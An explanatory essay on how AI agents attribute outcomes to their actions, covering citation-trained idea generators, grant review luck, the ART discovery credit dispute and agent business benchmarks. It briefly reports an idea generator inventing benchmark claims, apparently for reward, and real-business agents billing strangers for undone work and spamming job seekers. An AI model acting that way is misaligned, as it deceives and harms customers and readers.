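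The larger version of Scientific Judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6%, so the trained model's lead over it could easily be due to chance. On papers from 2025, after the training period, Scientific Judge scored 83.1%.

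The results for Scientific Thinker are harder to interpret. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, but three other language models preferred Scientific Thinker's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge not trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to write ideas that a language model prefers, and the citation data added 8.5 points.

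In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sorted about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 into five levels by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. A language model extracted each paper's research goal and central idea, leaving out the results. They trained a reward model on half the papers to predict the citation level from the goal and idea. They used the other half to train a generator, first to imitate the ideas in real papers and then, by reinforcement learning, to write ideas that the reward model scored highly.

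The reward model chose the correct level 48.0% of the time and was within one level 90.6% of the time. GPT-5, without training, was correct 27.7% of the time, and random guessing would give about 20%. To test the generator, three language models compared its ideas with the real paper's idea for the same goal. By majority vote, they judged 51.7% of the final version's ideas impactful, against 30.7% for the original model and 26.6% for the version trained only by imitation. All three ranked the final version first, but GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of its ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%.

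In one published example, the generator was asked for an idea about detecting fake faces. It described a new system and added that the system achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, though no such system existed. Highly cited papers often contain such claims, so the generator may have learned to write them because they earn a higher reward.

### Does an idea that predicts citations also cause them?

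The two groups controlled for different things.

| Possible confounder | Tong and colleagues | Kale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Both papers in a pair come from the same narrow category | All papers are in or near computer science |
| Date | Both papers have similar dates | Citations divided by the paper's age |
| Research goal | Not matched in training, but one test used pairs on similar topics | The model reads the goal, but each goal comes from a single paper |
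| Author's standing | Not matched in training, but one test used pairs linked to the same academic | Not matched |
| Journal or conference | Not matched | Not matched |

In Tong and colleagues' extra tests, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer scientist or dealt with closely related topics. An author's fame therefore can't explain everything Scientific Judge learned. But the same professor may write one paper with a famous colleague and another with a new student, and may send them to different conferences.

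In one of the paper's examples, Scientific Judge correctly picks a training algorithm over a method for producing training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer. The algorithm came from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, which many researchers use, and some would have cited the algorithm for that reason alone.

Kale and colleagues criticise the earlier work for comparing papers that have different goals. Their own reward model takes the goal as input, but it is still trained on papers that each have a different goal, so it could predict citations partly from how fashionable the goal is. The last stage of training is less exposed to this problem because it compares the generator's ideas only with other ideas for the same goal. The generator can't increase its reward by switching to a more popular goal, though it may do so by mentioning a popular method.

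A model can predict citations very well even if the choice of idea has no effect on them. Suppose well-known laboratories write 80% of the papers on topic X and 20% of those on topic Y. Their papers get 30 citations each and all other papers get 10, regardless of topic. Pair each X paper with a Y paper at random and drop the ties, as Tong and colleagues dropped pairs with similar counts. The X paper has more citations in 64% of the original pairs and the Y paper has more in 4%, so a model that always picks X is right in 94% of the remaining pairs (64 ÷ 68). But a lesser-known laboratory that moved from Y to X because of the model's prediction would still get 10 citations per paper.

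Measuring the effect of an idea requires assigning ideas at random and carrying them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly gave each of 43 researchers an idea written either by a human expert or by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The model's ideas had scored higher than the experts' before anyone carried them out, but their scores fell much further afterwards, which erased the advantage. The models were from 2024, so the study can't show how good current models' ideas are. But it shows that readers can misjudge an idea that nobody has tried, and the ideas from both citation-trained generators have so far been judged only by readers.

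### How much luck is there in a grant?

A funding decision looks more like a sale because it arrives within months and is either yes or no, but it depends heavily on who reads the proposal. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) drew repeatedly from panel members' scores for 2,705 Australian medical proposals. About 9% of the proposals were funded in every draw, 61% were never funded, and the other 29% depended on whose scores were drawn.

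Agreement can be lower still among good proposals. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists review 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality in their scores or written comments. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the study shows how little reviewers agree when choosing among strong proposals, as they must when money is short. It can't show whether they agree on which proposals are poor.

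This luck is useful to anyone who wants to know what a grant achieves. Funded scientists usually publish more than unfunded ones, but they might have done so anyway, since reviewers try to pick the better scientists. Suppose a funder supports every proposal with a score of at least 80. An applicant with 81 and another with 79 probably differ more in their luck with reviewers than in ability, so comparing such applicants comes close to a randomised experiment. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. If c is the funding line, the effect of an award on a later outcome Y is

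(average Y just above c) − (average Y just below c)

where both averages are estimated as close to the line as the data allow. The method requires that applicants can't place themselves precisely on one side of the line, and that nothing else changes there.

Funders sometimes make exceptions to their cutoff for awards. If 80% of applicants just above the cutoff get an award and 20% of those just below it do, crossing the cutoff raises the chance of an award by 60 percentage points. If crossing it also raises later output by 0.6 papers, the effect of an award is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one paper.

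In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used the NIH's funding line in this way to estimate that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%, probably because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Small companies seem to have fewer alternatives. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell found that an early-stage grant from the US Department of Energy roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%.

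A narrow win can also affect later decisions. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) found that young scientists in the Netherlands who scored just above the funding cutoff won more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those just below it. Better research did not appear to explain the gap, which arose partly because the losers applied for less. An agent that learned from the proposals of well-funded scientists would therefore partly copy people who had been lucky early on.

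*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that narrowly missing an NIH grant raised a young scientist's chance of leaving the NIH system by more than 10%. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the papers from near-miss applicants over the next five years were among the most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for narrow winners. The researchers tested whether the near-miss group did better only because its weaker scientists had left, and concluded that this could not account for the whole difference.

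All of these results apply to applicants near the line, and a grant might do more or less for the strongest ones. They also measure the effect of the money. Evaluating an agent that writes proposals requires measuring how its writing affects the decision, and comparing applicants on either side of the line doesn't show that.

### What an agent can learn from one rejection

Suppose an agent has a new way of structuring proposals. If the structure is good, each proposal has a 30% chance of funding, and if it is bad, a 10% chance. The agent starts out thinking the two equally likely. After one rejection, the probability that the structure is good is

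0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 44%

The rejection has lowered the probability by only 6 percentage points, because most proposals fail with or without the structure. An award would have raised it to 75%. If each proposal's chance is independent of the others, it would take 12 rejections in a row to bring the probability below 5%, or six years at two proposals a year.

Scores contain more information than a yes or no, but the reviewers' disagreement limits it. If r is the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal, the share of the variation in the average of k scores that reflects the proposals themselves is

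kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is r = 0.2, differences between proposals account for 43% of the variation in average scores with three reviewers and 71% with ten. The rest comes from which reviewers each proposal happened to get.

The written comments are the most useful part of a rejection. If a reviewer points out that the budget exceeds the limit or that an experiment has no control group, the agent can check and fix this immediately, without statistics. But if a reviewer says the proposal isn't ambitious enough, the next reviewer may think the opposite, and an agent that rewrites all its proposals in response is probably fitting one person's taste.

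Learning a general lesson about style would take far more cases. If a change raised the success rate from 20% to 25%, an experiment would need about 1,100 proposals per group to detect it. A large university might send out that many in a few years, but a single laboratory never will. It could instead pay experienced reviewers to each score one of two versions of the same proposal, assigned at random. The results would arrive in weeks, but they would measure only a surrogate, the opinion of reviewers who have no money to award.

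### Who discovered the CRISPR-like enzyme system?

In September 2026 a dispute began over how much credit AI agents should get for a discovery in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an unusual system in DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR as a strange pattern of repeats in DNA. It is a bacterial defence system that they later turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a known type of enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats.

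Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search, in which about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes that write DNA from RNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20, which they described in reports for people to read. Human scientists later found in laboratory tests that the repeats were active during infection, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

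Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, told CNN in October that his own unpublished work contained "essentially the same finding". His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He thought it more plausible that people and existing knowledge had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. In a reply quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

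Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ. Its announcement limited that role to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Chief executive Dario Amodei credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that the technical paper describes a search without human intervention, followed by an analysis that the human authors directed while Claude wrote and ran the code. These accounts could all be true if the announcement covered only the search. But Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, who could have contributed a great deal through a well-chosen prompt.

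The dispute combines several questions. One is who noticed the repeats first, which dated documents could answer. Another is whether Claude had learned about them from the Copenhagen team. A third is what the agents added to what the same biologists would have found with ordinary software. The records that would help most are:

- the full prompt, its earlier drafts and any previous searches that failed;
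- the logs of all the agents' sessions, including the papers and databases they consulted;
- all 20 reports, with a note of who selected ART from them and why;
- the messages between the authors and Claude during the second phase;
- an independent check of whether the Copenhagen team's text was in Claude's training data, and of who had access to its conversations;
- dated copies of Mestre's drafts and analyses.

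Logs alone can't show what would have happened with a different prompt, but in this rare case Anthropic could find out by running the search again, because the DNA database hasn't changed. If ART appeared among the final 20 in nine of ten runs with the original prompt but in only one of ten with a prompt written by a non-biologist, the prompt would deserve much of the credit. Anthropic could test the other suspicion by running a model that finished training before the Copenhagen team first used Claude, provided that model was capable enough. Each run would take only 21 hours.

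Even if the agents found ART unaided, their causal effect may be small. The Copenhagen team had studied these enzymes for four years, and Mestre said the team had known of the repeats for more than a year. If the team was about to publish, the agents brought the finding forward by perhaps a few months. The agents would deserve more credit if Anthropic's laboratory works out what ART does sooner than anyone else would have.

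### When experiments are fast

Attribution is much easier in research that gives quick, repeatable results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight machine learning problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. Each participant, human or AI, described experiments in words, and the same separate model wrote and ran the code for all of them, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip, and scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes.

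The measure was how much computing time a participant needed to reach a given score. On average, the best human attempt at a problem needed 2.3 times as much as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight problems and the results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 and one other model also refused one of the eight. But each model made six attempts at every problem it agreed to work on, all from the same starting point, which a laboratory can't do with a five-year project.

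Repeating an experiment also shows how much of its result is due to chance. In a related test, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much the scores varied by chance. The best human participants also measured this variation at the start, and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. In the runs that the researchers reviewed, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and it often combined several training runs in one experiment, while people usually made one change at a time. So even with fast feedback, an agent can credit a change for an improvement that was due to chance.

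The models also benefited from a clear score. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human level. The human experts had worked with the score, so this comparison is unfair to the model, and with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. Still, most research is closer to the hidden-score version, since scientists usually have to invent their own measure of progress.

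TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to study. A language model searched the literature for precedents for 540 solutions that models submitted, and found none with a truly new component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The human experts' solutions had no truly new components either, so the problems may not have required any.

Jaffe and Sherburn also cite reports that agents already do a large amount of the research inside leading AI companies. A company can score much of this work one short task at a time. Suppose its agents complete 80% of their tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of their tasks writing code to serve models to users.

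Someone can check work like this within a day, so the success rates are a fairly direct measure of what the agents can do. But the staff's choice of which tasks to hand over can change the average. If both rates stayed the same and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 40%, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The average could also understate progress if staff started handing over harder tasks. Giving each new agent the same fixed set of tasks would remove this problem, but it would not show how much a completed task contributed to the research. An agent may perfectly monitor a training run that is testing a bad idea.

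## How well do AI agents learn from business outcomes, and does attribution limit their progress?

An agent running a company rarely gets the quick scores that help agents choose machine learning experiments. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests how agents manage without such scores by having language models run a simulated software company for 500 days. Other groups have given agents real money and customers.

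### A simulated company

In CEO-Bench, the agent starts with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the cash it has on the last day, and the run ends early if the company goes bankrupt. Every simulated week, the agent can set prices, buy advertising, improve the product and negotiate with large customers. It can also write programs to analyse 19 tables of company data. The market contains 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum quality for any given price.

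Most decisions affect cash immediately and have other effects later. For example, cutting the support budget saves money the same day but leaves customers' problems unresolved, which lowers the quality they perceive. Customers who find the quality too low for the price cancel on their monthly billing day, so the cancellations from one cut are spread over several weeks and overlap with the effects of later decisions. Unhappy customers also damage the company's reputation, which reduces new sign-ups, including in related customer groups.

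Advertising involves confounders too. For each customer group, the simulator calculates roughly

expected new leads = market conditions × (spending on channel 1 × yield of channel 1 + spending on channel 2 × yield of channel 2 + … + referrals)

Market conditions include the season, the economy and sudden surges in demand. The agent doesn't see the yields, which differ between groups. Suppose that for the same spending, channel A normally brings 10 leads a day and channel B brings 8. If the agent uses A in an ordinary month and B during a surge that doubles demand, B brings 16 leads a day and looks 60% better than A. If the agent spends equally on both on the same days, the surge helps both and A stays ahead. At the normal rates, the agent would need about five weeks of equal spending to detect the difference with 80% power.

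An agent that chose channels at random would put 20% of its advertising money into the best channel for each group. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded that share, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell below it. Those three models also went bankrupt in every run. But the five models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that poor channel choices caused the bankruptcies.

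Each model had three runs. The table gives results for some of the 16 models and for a simple program that follows fixed rules.

| Model | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
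| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |

All the runs used the same random seed, so every agent started in the same market. The large differences between runs of the same model therefore came mostly from its own choices, which vary from run to run and have effects that accumulate. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. From these three runs, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of survival is about 1% to 91%. Fable 5 survived twice, which is far too little evidence to call it more reliable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking models by their best run also favours those whose results vary most.

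The rule-based program beat every model, but it had help that no real company gets. It charged fixed prices, served one group of customers, and spent $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and $750 on advertising through the best channel, which it looked up in the simulator's own table. Its settings were also the best of 24 combinations that Chen and colleagues had tried for the full 500 days on the same seed. The program's score is good evidence that better strategies existed, but it is only weak evidence that a simple rule would beat an AI agent in a market that nobody can replay.

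The models did better in an earlier version of the results. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that the program beat nearly all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores in the table probably understate what agents can do now.

It is hard to tell how much of the models' trouble came from delay. In a separate test with only 50 simulated days, no model finished with more than its starting cash, but a short run also leaves less time to earn back an investment. In its best full run, Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30. The software around the model also mattered. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both programs are built for software engineering, and both models took fewer actions per simulated day when using them.

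The better models were good at forecasting. On day 231, Opus 4.8 looked at customers who had joined in the first 70 days and were due to pay again. It found that 71% of those on plan A had cancelled, compared with 3% on plan B, and used these rates to predict the next week's revenue. This is a sound use of the data, because a forecast only requires the pattern to continue. But the figures don't show that moving customers from plan A to plan B would reduce cancellations, because customers chose their own plans, and those who chose plan A may have had different budgets or needs from those who chose plan B.

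### Real customers

Agents with real customers have had very few sales to learn from. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300 and a computer for 72 hours. They earned nothing, so they had no sales to attribute to their actions. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam, and Muse put itself to sleep for over 40 hours in a row.

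In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon did slightly better. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, each model ran five businesses it had invented. The 15 businesses made 12 sales in total, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 and that every sale came through Google advertisements.

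| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything, because it spent the least. If a developer trained agents on profit after 77 hours, training would favour doing nothing, even if Fable's businesses would have become profitable within months. The ranking is also uncertain, because the gap between Astra and Fable is $113 per business, only about 1.3 times its standard error.

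Fable's agents had too little traffic to work out which changes helped. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on their advertisements led to a purchase, so 11 sales would have taken about 650 clicks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new web page doubled that rate to 3.4%, an agent would need about 1,350 clicks on each version of the page. That is about 2,700 clicks, or about four times as many as Fable's five businesses received in total.

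But poor attribution can't explain most of these failures. Businesses run by people typically turn about 4% of clicks into sales, so Fable sold less well from the start. Astra turned away paying customers because it misread a rule about delivery times. An agent could avoid such mistakes without learning from delayed outcomes. A few days is also too short to show how much an agent would learn from its sales.

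### Learning from verdicts and corrections

An agent can improve after deployment without changes to its model's weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave agents a memory where they could write rules after each task and look them up later. The tasks were 97 conversations with simulated bank customers, and the agents could search about 700 policy documents. A task counted as solved if the bank's database ended up exactly as it should. The agents attempted every task four times.

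Some agents learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. Others also received the correct sequence of actions whenever they failed.

| Model and feedback | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
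| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the original and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Verdicts alone added 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 7.2). Corrections were more useful on the hardest tasks. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without a memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and five with verdicts. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. They ran each condition once, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

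The conditions for learning were far better than in sales. Every verdict was correct and arrived before the agent's next attempt at the same task. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in real use can be late, missing or wrong, but their study does not cover such noise. They expect other parts of their memory system to deal with it, such as the part that ranks rules by how much agents have come to trust them.

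Even occasional wrong verdicts could badly mislead an agent when success is rare. With verdicts alone, Mistral Large solved five of the 97 tasks on its first attempt. If one verdict in ten had been wrong at random, about nine of the 92 failures would have counted as successes, alongside four or five real ones. About two thirds of the methods the agent recorded as working would then have been wrong. Later attempts could expose some of these mistakes, but only because the agent was given the same tasks again.

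The lessons also helped mainly with repeated tasks. The agents succeeded on first attempts about as often with a memory as without one, even though by the last few tasks that memory contained lessons from most of the others. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule. Such lessons could still be valuable at a bank, which may see the same kind of request hundreds of times, but a sales agent has to learn something from one buyer that applies to the next.

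The lessons transferred between models. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with the rules that Sonnet 5 had saved, more often than it did with its own. An agent could therefore pass on a lesson about selling to many others, even if the lesson is false.

### The argument that a business can't be replayed

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the difficulty of repeating real-world tasks will hold back the current way of training AI. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) argues that developers need tasks that a computer can check for success and that can be run thousands of times from the same starting point. They can restart from the same faulty program many times, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising buying things on its site, although developers can build imitation websites instead.

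Building a business is even harder to repeat, because the result depends on other people and may take years. Patel thinks developers can't vary a model's actions thousands of times to isolate what worked. He concludes that AI systems will have to learn from small amounts of ambiguous experience, as people do, and that current training methods are very bad at this.

One of his examples is Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits as programmers type. It does keep learning after deployment, but only about which suggestions people accept, and it has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from. If people accept 30% of suggestions and a change to the model would raise this to 30.1%, detecting the change would take about 3.3 million requests per group, which Cursor could collect in under half an hour. Requests from the same programmer are not independent, so the real number would be higher,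 but Cursor would still have its answer far sooner than the software company would.

Attribution is also easier for Cursor, because each suggestion is a single action that the programmer usually accepts or ignores within seconds. But like AdLlama's clicks, acceptance is only a surrogate, in this case for useful code, because a programmer may accept an edit that causes a fault weeks later.

Patel discusses two ways for a model to learn more from less experience. In the first, called on-policy self-distillation, a model works on a job until it has built up a lot of useful context. Developers then train a copy that lacks this context to make the same predictions. This method needs no final reward, and the copy gets feedback on every word. But if the experienced model wrongly attributes last month's sales to demonstrations, the copy will learn to act on the same mistake.

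He calls the second idea dreaming and considers it much more speculative. The model builds a simulation of its job and practises in it. A program called EfficientZero learned Atari games this way. After two hours of play, it could beat a novice who had played for as long, partly because it simulated dozens of games for every step of the real one. But a game's rules stay fixed, and the program soon detected errors in its simulation. Buyers simulated from old sales records would repeat the records' selection bias, so the agent would get better at pleasing simulated buyers who differ from real ones.

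Andon Labs uses simulations for a narrower purpose. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, the company copies the state of a real business into a "digital clone" so it can repeat a test from the same point. This works well for studying the agent's behaviour, such as how often it lies to a supplier, but it can't show how real customers would have responded to a different offer.

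### Can skill and reasoning replace data?

Some replies to Patel's argument address the scarcity of outcomes much better than they address confounding.

AI companies are betting that skills learned on repeatable tasks will transfer to tasks that can't be repeated. If an agent can already write clearly, plan ahead and recover from mistakes, it has less to learn from sales. CEO-Bench gives this view limited support. In their best runs, three general-purpose models finished with more money than they started with, although none matched the rule-based program. Patel calls the question open, citing a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models trained on short texts can get worse on long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

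Transferred skill could also help with confounding, because a well-trained agent would know to randomise some of its offers and record the probabilities it used. But even a skilled agent can't tell which of last year's leads were ready to buy if nobody recorded it.

Another reply is that a model can reason about why something worked. Suppose the sales agent works out that a demonstration should matter only to buyers who doubt that the software can import their old data. It asks every lead, and 5% have this doubt. A demonstration raises their chance of signing from 10% to 30% and has no effect on other leads. The average effect over all leads is still 1 percentage point.

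| Which leads the agent tests | Effect among them | Leads needed in total | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leads | 1 point | 29,400 | Almost 15 years |
| Those who doubt the import | 20 points | About 120 | 14 months |

In this case, reasoning about where to look reduces the number of leads the agent needs by a factor of about 250. The agent still has to randomise offers among the doubtful leads, or it may again offer demonstrations mostly to those with money to spend. If its theory is wrong and demonstrations help everyone by a single point, the test will probably miss this effect, and the agent would learn that its theory was wrong but not that demonstrations work.

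Reasoning about mechanisms can also help an agent decide which confounders to record and rule out implausible explanations. For example, an email that a buyer never opened probably did not persuade them. But a language model can produce a convincing story for almost any result. If a lead signs after a demonstration, the agent can attribute the sale to the demonstration, the buyer's deadline or a rival's mistake. People close to the work can also misjudge causes. In METR's first trial, experienced developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

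A further reply is that customers and colleagues can give explanations as well as verdicts. A yes-or-no result contains at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin flip. If 10% of leads sign, each result contains about half a bit on average, and very little of that concerns the demonstration. If a random half of leads get a demonstration, and 11% of them sign compared with 10% of the others, each result contains only about 0.0002 bits about whether the lead had one.

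An agent can learn much more from a single sentence of feedback. If a buyer writes that the finance director approved the purchase after seeing the invoices import correctly, the agent learns about both the demonstration and who had to approve the purchase. In the bank experiment, corrections helped Mistral Large solve more than four times as many previously unsolved tasks as verdicts did, which also suggests that richer feedback is better. But those corrections were the known right answers. In sales, even an expert who reads a lost buyer's emails can only suggest what might have worked.

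Explanations can reduce confounding when they reveal a hidden cause, such as a budget the board has just approved. They can also introduce selection bias, because the people who explain themselves are not typical. CEO-Bench imitates this in its simulated social media, where large, influential or very dissatisfied customers are more likely to post. Real buyers may also politely blame the price when they actually thought the product was poor.

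Models may also need less data as training methods improve. More capable models probably learn more from each example. AI companies have strong reasons to reduce the data their models need, but there is little public evidence of how much progress they have made in reinforcement learning. Companies can also use far more computing power on each outcome, for instance by having a model review a lost sale in detail.

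Better use of data would help with scarcity up to a point. Given only the signing rates, a competent statistician would need the 14,700 leads per group. A learning algorithm that needs a hundred times as many could improve a great deal, but it can't go below that number without extra information, such as a good theory or an explanation from the buyer. Better use of data would not reduce confounding, so an efficient learner with biased records would reach the wrong answer sooner.

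People face the same limit. A salesperson with 100 leads a year can't detect a one-point effect from results either, yet some people sell very well. They learn from colleagues, from what buyers tell them and from how each conversation goes. An agent could learn to sell well in the same ways, so poor attribution may limit what it learns from late outcomes more than it limits how well it eventually performs. The limit matters most for questions that general knowledge can't answer, such as whether this company's demonstrations are worth offering.

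### Many copies in one market

AI agents have an advantage over people because every copy can learn from what happens to the others. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 models will improve mainly through the experience of all their users. The software company could get this benefit by pooling its leads with those of 14 similar firms.

However, extra records are useful for attribution only if some copies act differently. If n is the number of leads and p is the share that receive an action at random, the comparison contains as much information as an even split of

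4p(1 − p)n

leads. With the 15 firms' 30,000 leads a year and an even split, detecting a one-point effect takes about a year. If the copies offer demonstrations to 99% of leads, the 30,000 are worth about 1,200, and it takes 25 years. If every copy offers a demonstration to every lead, the formula gives zero. The records then show very precisely how many leads sign with a demonstration, but contain no information about how many would sign without one.

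Copies of one model tend to act alike because they share the same weights and often have similar instructions. Any differences may come from how each company set up its agent. If so, comparing the agents means comparing the companies, and 15 companies provide at most 15 independent comparisons, however many leads they have. Companies that choose a more active agent may also already have better products. If the copies sell in the same market, much of the luck affecting their results is shared, as it was for the trading agents that all bought the same few tokens.

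The supplier could solve much of this by having each copy vary some actions at random within each company. It would still have to watch for effects that appear only when many copies do the same thing. For example, few buyers will notice a pattern if one agent in a hundred offers a discount at the end of each quarter, but if every agent does so, buyers may learn to wait, which would reduce sales early in the quarter.
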